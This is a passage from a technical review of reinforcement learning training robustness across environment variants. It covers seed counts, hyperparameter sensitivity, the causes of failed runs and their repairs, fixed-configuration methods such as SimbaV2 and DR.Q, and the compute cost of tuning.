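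The number of seeds needed to compare two procedures depends on the difference one wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the arithmetic for scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per procedure, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. These figures fit the usual formula

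n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. It gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The σ has to come from separate training runs. The spread between test episodes of a single policy is a different quantity, and putting it in the formula gives a meaningless answer. Success rates take even more runs: by a similar formula, telling a procedure that succeeds 90 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time takes about 200 runs of each.

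Wu suggests saving compute by running both procedures under matched conditions and analysing the differences within each pair. In a family of environments, one can pair the runs by variant. Differences in difficulty between variants then cancel out, leaving only the difference between the procedures and the noise between seeds.

Seeds still matter a great deal. In *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a robot simulator, five PPO runs with the same seed on a hovering task produced coinciding learning curves, while five runs that differed only in their seeds produced widely spread curves.

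Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested how many seeds are enough for a set of tasks in which agents must earn reward while keeping a cost, such as collisions, below a limit. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about ±5 per cent on the easiest tasks to ±30 per cent on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not. An engineer who stopped at three seeds would not have known that the results varied this much.

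Some kinds of reinforcement learning are less noisy. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average variances between seeds of only 0.001 to 0.006 for offline agents that learn to reach goals, or standard deviations of roughly 0.03 to 0.08 in the success rate. One likely reason is that these agents all learn from the same recorded data. When an agent collects its own data, a small difference early in training can change all the data it collects afterwards.

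Reporting is still poor in some fields. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs, while only 22 ran several and analysed the variation. Wu advises about 10 to 20 runs, which is reasonable for estimating an average. But the table above shows that even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14 per cent.

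### Solvable variants on which training stalled

In the central early study of training robustness across a family of tasks, Jayawardana and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when an agent is retrained on each variant of a task. Their first experiment used five variants of each of three control tasks: the quadcopter course mentioned earlier, a pendulum that had to swing upright and a swimming robot with three segments. They checked that the motors were strong enough to solve every variant, then trained separate policies on each one with PPO, with TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a close predecessor of PPO) and with TD3, which learns from a store of past experience.

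With PPO, training stalled on four of the 15 variants:

| Task | What varied | Training steps | Variants on which PPO stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | length of the upper and lower obstacles | 2 million | 2 of 5 |
| Pendulum | mass from 1 to 3, length from 1 to 10 | 2 million | 1 of 5 |
| Swimmer | size of the body segments | 5 million | 1 of 5 |

Training may have failed more often than the four stalled variants in 15 suggest, because when some runs on a variant succeeded and others failed, the researchers plotted only the successful ones. Every run therefore failed on the four stalled variants, and an unknown number failed on the other 11. The experiment shows that small changes to a task can make a standard algorithm fail, but the plotted results can't be used to calculate a success rate.

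The variant also affected how the algorithms compared. On the quadcopter course with obstacle lengths of 0 and 6, PPO and TRPO did equally well. With lengths of 0.5 and 3, PPO scored about 0.75 higher, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. Testing only the first course would have missed this difference. The variants the researchers had chosen as the simplest generally gave better results than the others, so a benchmark built on a simplified version of a task will tend to overstate how well the methods work.

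Jayawardana and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that some variants are harder to explore. In a narrower course, the quadcopter has to try particular actions that it would not need in a wide one, and it cannot learn from actions it never tries. The second is that people design the reward for one variant and then reuse it for the rest. The standard pendulum reward penalises the use of force, and a penalty that suits a light pendulum may discourage an agent from using the force that a heavy one requires.

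Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers present them as hypotheses and did not test them separately. Under the second, if the penalty is large enough, leaving a heavy pendulum hanging may earn a higher return than swinging it up. Training would then have found a good policy for the reward as written, and the fault would lie with the reward. The check on motor power shows that the swing-up is physically possible, but not that it earns the higher return. An engineer facing a stalled variant can check this by comparing the return of a known successful sequence of actions with that of the stalled policy.

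### From one intersection to 164

The second experiment was the comparison of traffic signal controllers in which a tuned fixed schedule and max pressure beat all four learning methods on average. Jayawardana and colleagues analysed 345 intersections with signals in Salt Lake City and found 164 distinct configurations, defined by number and length of lanes, speed limit, vehicle flow and number of turning lanes. They took the six methods from an existing benchmark and weighted the results by how often each configuration occurred in the city. They scored each method by its average delay per vehicle, scaled against an untuned fixed schedule, so lower scores were better.

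A single intersection from the benchmark had given a quite different ranking. The sharpest reversal concerned IPPO, which applies PPO to each signal independently. On the benchmark intersection it scored 0.84, clearly better than the untuned schedule. Across Salt Lake City it scored 1.7, far worse than the same schedule and the worst of the six methods. Wu's lecture gives the two rankings side by side:

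| Rank | Benchmark intersection | Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Max pressure | Tuned fixed schedule |
| 2 | IDQN | Max pressure |
| 3 | MPLight | IDQN |
| 4 | IPPO | MPLight |
| 5 | Tuned fixed schedule | MPLight* |
| 6 | MPLight* | IPPO |

IDQN is a deep Q-learning method, MPLight is a learning method based on traffic pressure, and MPLight* adds extra sensor information to MPLight. Three of the four learning methods beat the tuned schedule on the benchmark, but none beat it in the city.

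Jayawardana and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of test case. Researchers often pick one intersection, either arbitrarily or because it makes the task easier, and then adapt their methods to it. This distorts the estimates for learning methods more, because their results varied much more between intersections than those of the two simple controllers. Testing on one typical intersection therefore gives a tolerable estimate for a fixed schedule but a poor one for IPPO.

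This is evidence about training robustness, since each learning method was trained from scratch on each intersection, but it doesn't show why a method scored low. An unlucky seed, too little training, or hyperparameters chosen for another intersection would each produce the same low score. Luck is the least likely explanation for the averages, because it would largely cancel out over 164 configurations.

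The same pattern appeared on the 576 cart-pole variants. Four algorithms reached the maximum score on the standard cart-pole, but PPO reached it on only 61 per cent of the variants and TRPO on 56 per cent, while deep Q-learning and a random-search method did considerably worse. All four struggled on 17 per cent of the variants, some of which are probably impossible. PPO reached the maximum on only about 73 per cent of the rest.

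Researchers can remove the doubt about impossible variants by generating tasks whose best possible score is known. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) reports a study that did this with 160 unstable control problems. The researchers trained PPO on 80 of them with one optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights, and on the other 80 with a slightly different one. They then computed how far each policy fell short of the optimum. The variance of these shortfalls was about 2.6 times as large with one optimiser as with the other, so a seemingly minor choice had changed how consistent training was from problem to problem. The very small p-value (about 0.00002) may overstate the certainty, because the statistical test is sensitive to skewed data and shortfalls are often skewed, since they cannot go below zero.

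### When an easier environment trains a better agent

A policy trained on one variant of an environment sometimes performs better on another variant than a policy trained there. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2025) systematically studies such cases. Its title refers to the idea that a tennis player might prepare for a windy outdoor match by practising in a calm hall. The researchers built 60 variants of *PacMan*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. In many of them, they added random noise to the transition probabilities, so a *PacMan* ghost, for example, could occasionally make a move that the normal rules forbid. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5, divided it by the number of states, and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one.

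They then compared agents trained on each noisy game with agents trained on the version without noise, testing both on the noisy game. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind. In several games, the agents trained without noise scored higher. The effect also appeared with more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that could teleport or an opposing paddle that followed the ball. There were exceptions, such as one *PacMan* layout where the agents trained on the test game did better.

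With 500 agents in each group, luck with seeds is not a serious worry, but even tiny differences become statistically significant. A gap of only about a fifth of the standard deviation between agents would be enough to produce the reported p-values below 0.001, so these p-values are weak evidence that the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

To explain the effect, the researchers compared the state-action combinations that the two kinds of agent had tried. Both kinds had mostly tried the same combinations where the quiet-trained agents did better, but there were more combinations that only one kind had tried where the locally trained agents did better. This helps explain why quiet training sometimes fails, since an agent cannot prepare for situations it never meets, but it doesn't explain as well why quiet training is sometimes better. A natural guess is that noise makes the consequences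 of each action harder to estimate from a limited number of tries.

The paper also reports rank correlations of 0.43 for *PacMan* and 0.26 for *Pong* between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward. It defines the reward difference as the quiet-trained agent's reward minus the local agent's. Under that definition, a positive correlation contradicts the comparison of groups, so one of the signs is probably a mistake. Either way, correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained.

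The main experiments used Q-learning and the related method SARSA with tables instead of neural networks. In theory, Q-learning with a table reaches the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and reduces its learning rate suitably. The results therefore apply to 1,000 episodes of training with particular hyperparameters, and longer training might remove the effect. The supplement includes some results for a deep Q-network, but the paper lists the extension to deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

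### Measuring sensitivity to hyperparameters

A training procedure may fail on one variant of an environment only because its hyperparameters suit another variant. Whether this failure counts against its training robustness depends on whether the procedure includes tuning. An engineer who will use the same hyperparameters for every variant should measure success with those hyperparameters. If the engineer will retune for each variant, tuning is part of the procedure and should be included in the measurement.

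Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the difference between these two cases into a number. Let s(e, h) be the scaled score in environment e with hyperparameter settings h. Then

sensitivity = averageₑ [ maxₕ s(e, h) ] − maxₕ [ averageₑ s(e, h) ].

The first term is the average score when one picks the best settings for each environment separately. The second is the average score of the best single choice for all environments. An invented example with three choices of settings and two variants shows how it works:

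| Settings | Variant A | Variant B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

If the engineer tunes separately for each variant, they use settings 1 on A and settings 2 on B, for an average of 0.85. If they have to use the same settings on both, settings 3 are best, with an average of 0.65, although they are not the best on either variant alone. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which is how much the average falls without separate tuning.

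Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO and six modified versions of it on five simulated robots. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters and ran each of the 625 combinations 200 times for each algorithm on each robot, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. Some of the modifications rescale quantities inside the algorithm, which their advocates had presented as a way to make tuning easier. All three forms of rescaling the advantage (an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average) raised the score with separate tuning, but they also raised sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. None of the six modifications clearly improved both score and sensitivity.

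Low sensitivity is not good in itself, because an algorithm that fails equally with all settings has a sensitivity of zero. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the tuned score. They also warn that someone could lower an algorithm's sensitivity by adding easy environments on which any settings work. Two of their choices make their numbers less suitable for measuring failures. The score is the average return over the whole of training, so it mixes the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. They also excluded combinations that diverged in more than 10 per cent of runs and left diverging runs out of the averages for the rest, so the numbers omit the failures that should worry an engineer who can do only a few runs.

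Two algorithms can have the same value on this measure but need different amounts of tuning, since one may need a single hyperparameter adjusted per environment and another a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count the fewest hyperparameters that must be tuned per environment to reach 95 per cent of the fully tuned score. For some versions of PPO, the score levelled off once three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each one.

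### Whether good settings carry over

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* examines whether a hyperparameter value that beats another in one situation still does so in a different one. The study covered 12 hyperparameters, two agents based on Q-learning and 26 Atari games, with five seeds for each combination and about 108,000 runs in all. For each hyperparameter, the researchers ranked the values tested and measured how far each value's rank moved between situations. Their score is the average movement divided by the largest possible movement, so it is 0 if the ranking never changes.

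For example, suppose three learning rates rank first, second and third in one game, and third, second and first in another. Two of them move by two places, the largest possible change, and one keeps its rank. The score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, which suggests that anyone switching between these games should tune the learning rate again.

Good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with all inconsistency scores below 0.5. They mostly did not carry over when training increased from 400,000 frames of play to 40 million. One of the least consistent hyperparameters was a small constant in the optimiser whose main purpose is to prevent division by very small numbers. The scores were highest, meaning that good values carried over least, when the researchers compared games. For example, the best batch sizes (the number of stored experiences used in each update)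 in *Kangaroo* were among the worst in *Gopher*.

The score uses the gap between a value's best and worst rank, which can grow but not shrink as situations are added. The gap will therefore tend to be larger across 26 games than across two agents or two amounts of training, even if the underlying consistency is the same. The reversed rankings in particular games are better evidence of inconsistency between games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites the study to argue against relying on aggregate scores, which hide such differences. Two Atari games also differ far more than two pole lengths, so settings may carry over better between similar variants of one task than between games.

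Omi and colleagues made the most extensive recent measurements, training 162,864 policies. Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92 per cent of their 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83 per cent after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, though, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings. An engineer with untested settings will therefore usually learn more from trying others than from rerunning the same ones with new seeds, but once the settings are good, the seed matters about as much. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried.

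Omi and colleagues also measured how much tuning helps on tasks that were not used to choose the settings. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average return in the recorded data, the default settings of a popular software library gave an interquartile mean of 0.47. Settings based on what had worked well in other environments gave 0.70, and full tuning on each dataset gave 0.93. The settings from other environments therefore closed about half the gap between the defaults and full tuning. These were offline algorithms, which do not have to explore, so the figures may not hold for agents that collect their own data.

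## Making one training recipe work across many environments

An engineer with twenty environment variants to train on would like to use the same algorithm and settings for all of them. Whether this can work depends on why training fails, because a more stable algorithm removes some causes but not those that lie in the task itself.

### Why a run fails on one variant and succeeds on the next

Sometimes the agent never finds a reward. Suppose the only reward comes after an obstacle, and passing the obstacle takes ten particular actions in a row, each of which an untrained agent picks half the time. The agent then succeeds in about one episode in 1,024, and fewer than 1 per cent of 5,000-episode training runs end without a reward. If a slightly longer obstacle takes 13 such actions, the agent succeeds in about one episode in 8,192, and 54 per cent of runs end without a reward. Changing the learning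 rate won't help in those runs, because the agent has no rewards to learn from.

Other failures start in the value estimates. Many algorithms train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q(s, a). Training moves the critic's estimate towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The target includes the critic's own prediction, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. Suppose each target is also too high by a further amount b, because the actor favours actions that the critic happens to overrate. The error e then settles where e = γe + b, which gives e = b/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a bias of only 0.5 grows into an error of 50. Real rewards can correct this, but the correction takes longer on a variant where the consequences of an action arrive late.

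The size of the rewards matters too. A critic usually learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target. If all rewards become ten times larger, so do the differences and the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. A learning rate that suited the old rewards may now overshoot. Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels this constant factor in the gradient, but its steps then stay the same size while the targets are ten times further away. Changing a pendulum's mass can have a similar effect, because a heavier pendulum needs more force and so incurs larger penalties.

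The actor's outputs can also saturate, meaning they get stuck at the limits of their range. Many controllers keep actions between −1 and 1 by passing the actor's raw output x through tanh, an S-shaped function. Each update to the actor is proportional to the slope of this function, 1 − tanh²(x), which is 0.42 at x = 1, 0.01 at x = 3 and 0.0002 at x = 5. If early updates push the raw outputs to 5 in every state, the actor applies full force whatever it observes, and the gradient that should correct this almost vanishes.

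Finally, a network can lose its ability to learn. Its data and targets change as the policy improves, and a network that has closely fitted the early data may adapt poorly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connect part of this instability to growing weights. If a vector of weights has grown from length 1 to length 10, an update of the same size turns it only about a tenth as far. The effective learning rate therefore drifts during training even if the nominal rate is fixed. This drift can do more damage on a variant that needs longer training.

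Each cause has effects that the score alone doesn't show, so it helps to record other measurements too, such as the number of episodes with any reward, the critic's estimates alongside the actual returns, the average action size, and the sizes of the gradients and weights.

### How Bjorck and colleagues traced their failed runs

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, used records like these to find out why training runs with identical settings end so differently. They studied DrQ-v2, an actor-critic agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images, on the five tasks in a standard benchmark where its scores had varied most. They trained 40 agents on each task, differing only in their seeds. When the task was to make a two-legged figure walk, most runs went well, but several had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 episodes, and most of those never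 did. Without these outliers, the task's variance would have been fairly small.

The researchers tested and rejected several explanations:

- **Unlucky starts.** They trained pairs of agents with the same initial weights and the same first experience, but with different random choices afterwards. The scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated.
- **Unforgiving tasks.** They replaced a growing share of a trained policy's actions with random ones, and the reward fell gradually instead of collapsing.
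- **Noisy evaluation.** Scores varied much less between test episodes than between training runs.
- **Poor image features.** They started training with image-processing layers from a successful run, but the average standard deviation barely moved, from 181 to 174.

Ten pairs per task are too few to rule out a weak effect of the starting weights, but they are evidence against the idea that these weights decide the outcome. The test with random actions began with a policy that already worked, so it doesn't show how hard that policy is to find.

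They accepted saturation as the explanation. In the failed walking runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to the limit of 1 throughout training, and the actor's gradients were tiny. The successful runs also started out saturated but escaped.

Bjorck and colleagues then tried several ways to stabilise training, running each with ten seeds. The most successful method divided the feature vector in the network's last hidden layer by its norm, so that large features could no longer produce huge outputs. Another added a small penalty on the actor's squared raw outputs.

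| Change | Average score, five tasks | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Penalty on large raw outputs | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Normalised features, actor only | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Normalised features, actor and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Learning rate raised gradually from zero | 384 | 169 | 423 |
| Gradients clipped to a length of 1 | 351 | 188 | 425 |
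| Spectral normalisation | 279 | 105 | 128 |

The penalty provides the best evidence that saturation caused the failures, because it acts only on the size of the actor's outputs and nearly eliminated the variance on the walking task. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced the variance too, but it also lowered the scores, so it is not a practical fix.

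The final agent combined normalised features, the penalty and some extra early training of the image layers. With 40 seeds per task, the average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82 and the average score rose from 405 to 594. On a set of 21 tasks, 16 of which had not been used to develop the agent, the average standard deviation was less than half that of the original agent, without retuning the hyperparameters.

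Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variance rarely gave rewards. DrQ-v2 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which counters overestimation but can make the agent too pessimistic about a reward it has seldom received. The researchers used the average instead of the lower estimate in the critics' targets, kept the lower estimate for training the actor, and trained the image layers for longer. The standard deviation across the 21 tasks was then less than a third of the original.

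The combined changes worsened results on two tasks, a running cheetah and a walking four-legged robot. A higher learning rate improved both, so the changes had altered which learning rate was suitable. Bjorck and colleagues tested only one kind of agent, with tanh outputs, and varied the seed but not the physics. Their work shows how a run can fail on a solvable task, but it doesn't measure how the failure rate changes from one variant to the next.

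### Repairing the reward and the time limit

It makes sense to check the task first, because no change to the network can fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. As with the heavy pendulum earlier, the engineer can compare the return of a known successful sequence of actions with that of the stalled policy, which takes a few minutes. If success earns less, the reward needs changing. If success earns more but the agent never achieves it, the engineer can add smaller rewards for progress or start some episodes close to the goal. However, an agent may learn to collect the rewards for progress without finishing the task.

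Time limits can corrupt the critic's targets. On the cart-pole with γ = 0.99, a pole that will stay up indefinitely has a value of 100. If the program treats the cut-off at step 500 as a fall, it drops the term γQ(s′, a′) from the target and leaves only the final reward of 1. The agent's four readings don't include the time, so the critic receives targets of 1 and 100 for the same state. When the limit exists only to keep training episodes short, the program should drop that term only after a real fall. Gymnasium reports falls and cut-offs separately for this reason. When the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input.

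### Normalising observations and returns

The next repair puts the numbers that enter the computation on a common scale. For observations, the program keeps a running mean μ and variance σ² of each reading o and gives the network

(o − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the cart-pole, the position can reach 2.4 while the angle stays below about 0.21 radians. Normalisation gives both a similar range, so the network doesn't have to learn large weights for the angle first. The running statistics then become part of the policy. Anyone who later tests the frozen policy on another variant should freeze them too, because otherwise the policy changes during the test.

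For rewards, SimbaV2, the network design that Lee and colleagues introduced, divides each reward by

max(√(σ_G² + ε), G_max/G_lim).

Here σ_G² is the running variance of the discounted return, G_max is the largest return so far, and G_lim is the largest return that the critic can represent. If returns vary by about 20 points on one variant and 200 on another, dividing by the standard deviation gives the critic targets with a similar spread on both, so one learning rate is more likely to suit both.

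Lee and colleagues scale the reward but don't subtract its mean, because shifting rewards can change which policy is best. In cart-pole, for example, the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps the pole up. Subtracting 2 from every reward turns that point into a penalty of 1 per step, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible.

### Stabilising the value network, then enlarging it

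Even with scaled rewards, one unusual return can produce a very large squared error. A categorical critic avoids this by turning the estimate into a classification. It divides the range of possible returns into bins with values δ₁, δ₂ and so on, and the network gives each bin a probability p_i. The value estimate is the average

Q(s, a) = Σ p_i δ_i.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, common in classification, between these probabilities and target probabilities q_i. The gradient of this loss with respect to each raw output is p_i − q_i, which lies between −1 and 1 however large the return is.

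*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) found that differences in reward scale matter most when one network learns many tasks together, because a squared error gives the tasks with the largest rewards the strongest gradients. Dividing each task's rewards by the largest return achieved on that task helped only partly, and adding a categorical loss balanced the gradients much better.

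SimbaV2 also addresses the drift in the effective learning rate. It rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update, and it rescales the features between layers in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' comparisons, the sizes of the weights, features and gradients stayed stable with SimbaV2 but fluctuated with its predecessor, SimBa.

Once the critic is stable, making it larger usually helps. *SimBa* (2024) normalises observations, uses layer normalisation to rescale the features inside the network, and adds connections that let each block's input bypass the block. A soft actor-critic agent with this network kept improving as the network grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters. Nauman and colleagues found that ordinary networks got worse as they grew, while normalised ones improved up to about 64 million parameters when trained on one task and beyond 250 million when trained on many.

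These designs reduce the differences between seeds but don't eliminate them. *V-Simba* (2026), which adapts SimBa to camera images, acknowledges that results still vary widely between seeds on a few tasks, such as hammering with a robot hand. *Short-to-Long* (2026) trains a chain of critics with progressively longer horizons. Across 144 combinations of task, algorithm, optimiser and network size, its average deviation between seeds was 31.8 points, only about 10 per cent lower than SimBa's 35.2. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that SimBa and SimbaV2 don't fully prevent critics from overfitting and becoming unstable.

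PPO can benefit from a related fix. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that spreads the network's features evenly in all directions. With this penalty and one set of hyperparameters, PPO learnt faster and more steadily on four simulated walking tasks. Four tasks are a small sample, and the paper's caution about sensitivity to hyperparameters also applies to its own method.

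### Automatic tuning

If a variant still stalls, a program can search for better settings, either by trying them at random or by building a statistical model of which settings have worked so far and trying similar ones. The search should cover more than the learning rate. In the offline experiments of Omi and colleagues, three hyperparameters typically accounted for most of an algorithm's sensitivity on a given dataset, but the three often differed between datasets. For an algorithm that predicts several actions at once, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of predicted actions mattered more on some datasets.

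Omi and colleagues also reused earlier searches. They pooled the best 10 per cent of trials from each environment and took the median value of each hyperparameter. This produced the settings that closed about half the gap between a library's defaults and full tuning. The median probably works because good values tend to fall in broad ranges that overlap between environments, while the single best setting from one environment may have done well largely by luck. An engineer could apply the same method to a few variants and use the resulting settings for the rest.

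### How far fixed configurations reach

Several research groups have tried to make tuning unnecessary. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on futures that the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that DreamerV3, with a single configuration, outperformed specialised methods. TD-MPC2 also learns a model and uses it to plan. BRC, by Nauman and colleagues, trains one large categorical critic on many tasks and gives it a learned list of numbers that identifies the task.

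*Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced DR.Q, the most recent of these methods. DR.Q trains the critic's features to predict the next state and reward, and it learns most often from experiences that are both recent and surprising.

| Method | Number of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | over 150 | outperformed specialised methods |
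| TD-MPC2 | 57 | average scaled return of 0.749 |
| SimBa | 57 | average scaled return of 0.818 |
| SimbaV2 | 57 | average scaled return of 0.848 |
| BRC | 283 | trained on many tasks at once, equalled or beat training on each alone |
| DR.Q | 73 | 15.5% above SimbaV2 on seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks |

The figures for TD-MPC2, SimBa and SimbaV2 come from Lee and colleagues and cover the same 57 tasks, so they can be compared with one another but not with the other rows. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) presents Dreamer 4 as the successor to DreamerV3. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data. This was a difficult task, but it adds little evidence about whether one recipe works across many environments.

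Papers can mean different things by "one configuration." Lyu and colleagues note that SimBa and SimbaV2 use two critics on one benchmark and one critic on the others. BRC uses one base algorithm for robots and another for Atari games. Nauman and colleagues write that BRC avoids the learning-rate schedules and rules for choosing the discount used in earlier work such as TD-MPC2 and SimbaV2. A rule that calculates the discount for each task needs no manual tuning, but the discount still changes from task to task.

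A fixed configuration can also run on every task and perform poorly. PPO, which Lyu and colleagues classify as fully fixed too, averaged 0.45 on five standard simulated robots after a million steps, while DreamerV3 averaged 0.76, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is TD3's score. DR.Q's average was far higher than both. Yet on Hopper, a one-legged robot with only three joints to control, DR.Q scored 2,504, compared with 3,022 for PPO and 3,226 for TD3. The intervals for DR.Q and PPO overlap, but DR.Q excels at controlling humanoids, so it might have been expected to win easily. Lyu and colleagues suggest that using the same hyperparameters for every task may explain the weak Hopper result. They also warn that DR.Q is not designed for tasks where rewards are hard to find.

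A training recipe that works across many environments can still be slow. Scientific American (2025) reports that DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond in Minecraft, while expert human players need 20 to 30 minutes.

### Benchmark tasks and fine variants

A training recipe that succeeds on 57 different tasks may still fail on some of 57 slightly different poles, even though the tasks differ far more than the poles do. Benchmark designers choose tasks that agents can solve and give each one a suitable reward. In the DeepMind Control Suite, which supplies many of these tasks, the highest possible return is 1,000 on every task. Variants of one task, however, usually share a single reward, which may suit some of them badly, as with the heavy pendulum.

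Researchers also develop their methods on these benchmarks, so the settings may suit the benchmark's conditions. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* describes one such case. The Rainbow agent had performed very well on Atari with 200 million frames of play, but it lost to a newer method, SimPLe, when both had only 400,000. After other researchers retuned Rainbow's hyperparameters for the shorter training run, it beat SimPLe. The paper concludes that no single set of hyperparameters will ever perform strongly in every environment.

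That conclusion goes further than its evidence. The study compared rankings, and a value can fall from first place to last even if the score drops by only a few points. It also tested two agents that lack most of the fixes described above. But the study shows that good results in one setting are weak evidence about another, even when the algorithm stays the same.

A few benchmark tasks are similar enough to count as variants of one another. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the easy and hard versions of a task in which a finger turns an object differ only in target size. In the results that Lyu and colleagues collected, SimbaV2 scores 953 on the easy version and 951 on the hard one, and DR.Q scores 956 and 949. On the cart-pole swing-up task, making the reward rare lowers SimbaV2's score from 880 to 848 and DR.Q's from 867 to 805. These small losses are encouraging, but each comparison contains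 only two variants, and the average scores don't show what share of runs failed.

Nauman and colleagues trained one policy for a simulated robot hand on a larger set of related tasks, covering 85 object shapes, then tested it on 29 new shapes. For each new shape, they froze the network weights and used about 300 steps of experience to choose the best of the task descriptions learnt in training. The hand then succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that joint training can produce one policy that works across a family of shapes, but it doesn't test training robustness, because they didn't train a separate policy from scratch on each new shape.

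To settle the question, researchers would need to train SimbaV2 or DR.Q from scratch, with every setting fixed, on each variant in a family like those of Jayawardana and colleagues. Their 15 quadcopter, pendulum and swimmer variants would be a good start, because all are known to be solvable and PPO stalled on some of them. With 20 seeds per variant, the test would take 300 runs for each method. The benchmark comparisons by Lee, Nauman, Lyu and their colleagues don't include this test. Until someone runs it, an engineer can reasonably start with one of these methods but shouldn't assume that it will train successfully on every variant.

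### What tuning each variant costs

Suppose an engineer wants to train five seeds on each of the 20 variants in a family. With a fixed recipe, this takes 100 training runs. Tuning each variant with 50 trials, the top of the range that Omi and colleagues recommend, adds 1,000 runs. In the Atari study on hyperparameter consistency, a run on one older graphics processor (GPU) took two to four hours with 400,000 frames of play and one to two days with 40 million.

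| Plan for 20 variants | Training runs | GPU time at 1–2 days per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe everywhere | 100 | 100–200 days |
| Tune on three variants, use the median settings everywhere | 250 | 250–500 days |
| Fixed recipe first, then tune and retrain on four stalled variants | 320 | 320–640 days |
| Tune separately on every variant | 1,100 | 1,100–2,200 days |

The count of four stalled variants is an assumption. The last two plans need fresh seeds for the final runs, because the best of 50 trials will partly reflect luck. Separate tuning may be worthwhile for a small family that will never change, since full tuning beat transferred settings by a wide margin in the offline experiments. If the family keeps growing, separate tuning would take another 55 runs for each new variant, compared with five for the fixed recipe.

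In most projects, it makes sense to run the fixed recipe on every variant first, then check the reward and time limit wherever training stalls, and tune only where a good policy has been shown to exist but training doesn't find it. If a policy trained on a neighbouring variant already works on the one where training fails, the engineer may not need to train on that variant.

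## Covering a range of tasks with a few trained policies

Suppose 30 per cent of training runs fail unpredictably. An engineer who trains once on each of 100 variants will get about 30 bad policies. Policies often work on neighbouring variants too. If a variant has three nearby policies that would each work on it if their training succeeded, all three will be bad only about 3 per cent of the time (0.3³). The engineer can therefore leave the training procedure as it is, train on a few well-chosen variants, and use whichever resulting policy works best on each of the others. The 3 per cent assumes that runs fail independently, so it is too low if training tends to fail on many neighbouring variants at once.

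### One policy per variant, one for all, or a handful

Independent training produces a separate policy for every variant. Multi-task training produces one policy for all variants, often with the context as an input. Domain randomisation is its best-known form. Multi-policy training produces a few policies and relies on each one to transfer to similar variants.

| Approach | Policies for N variants | Main risk | Needed when running |
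|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | N | one failed run leaves a variant without a good policy | which variant this is |
| Multi-task | 1 | learning one variant makes the policy worse on another | the context, or experience from which to infer it |
| Multi-policy | K, far fewer than N | some variants are too far from any trained one | a way to pick the right policy |

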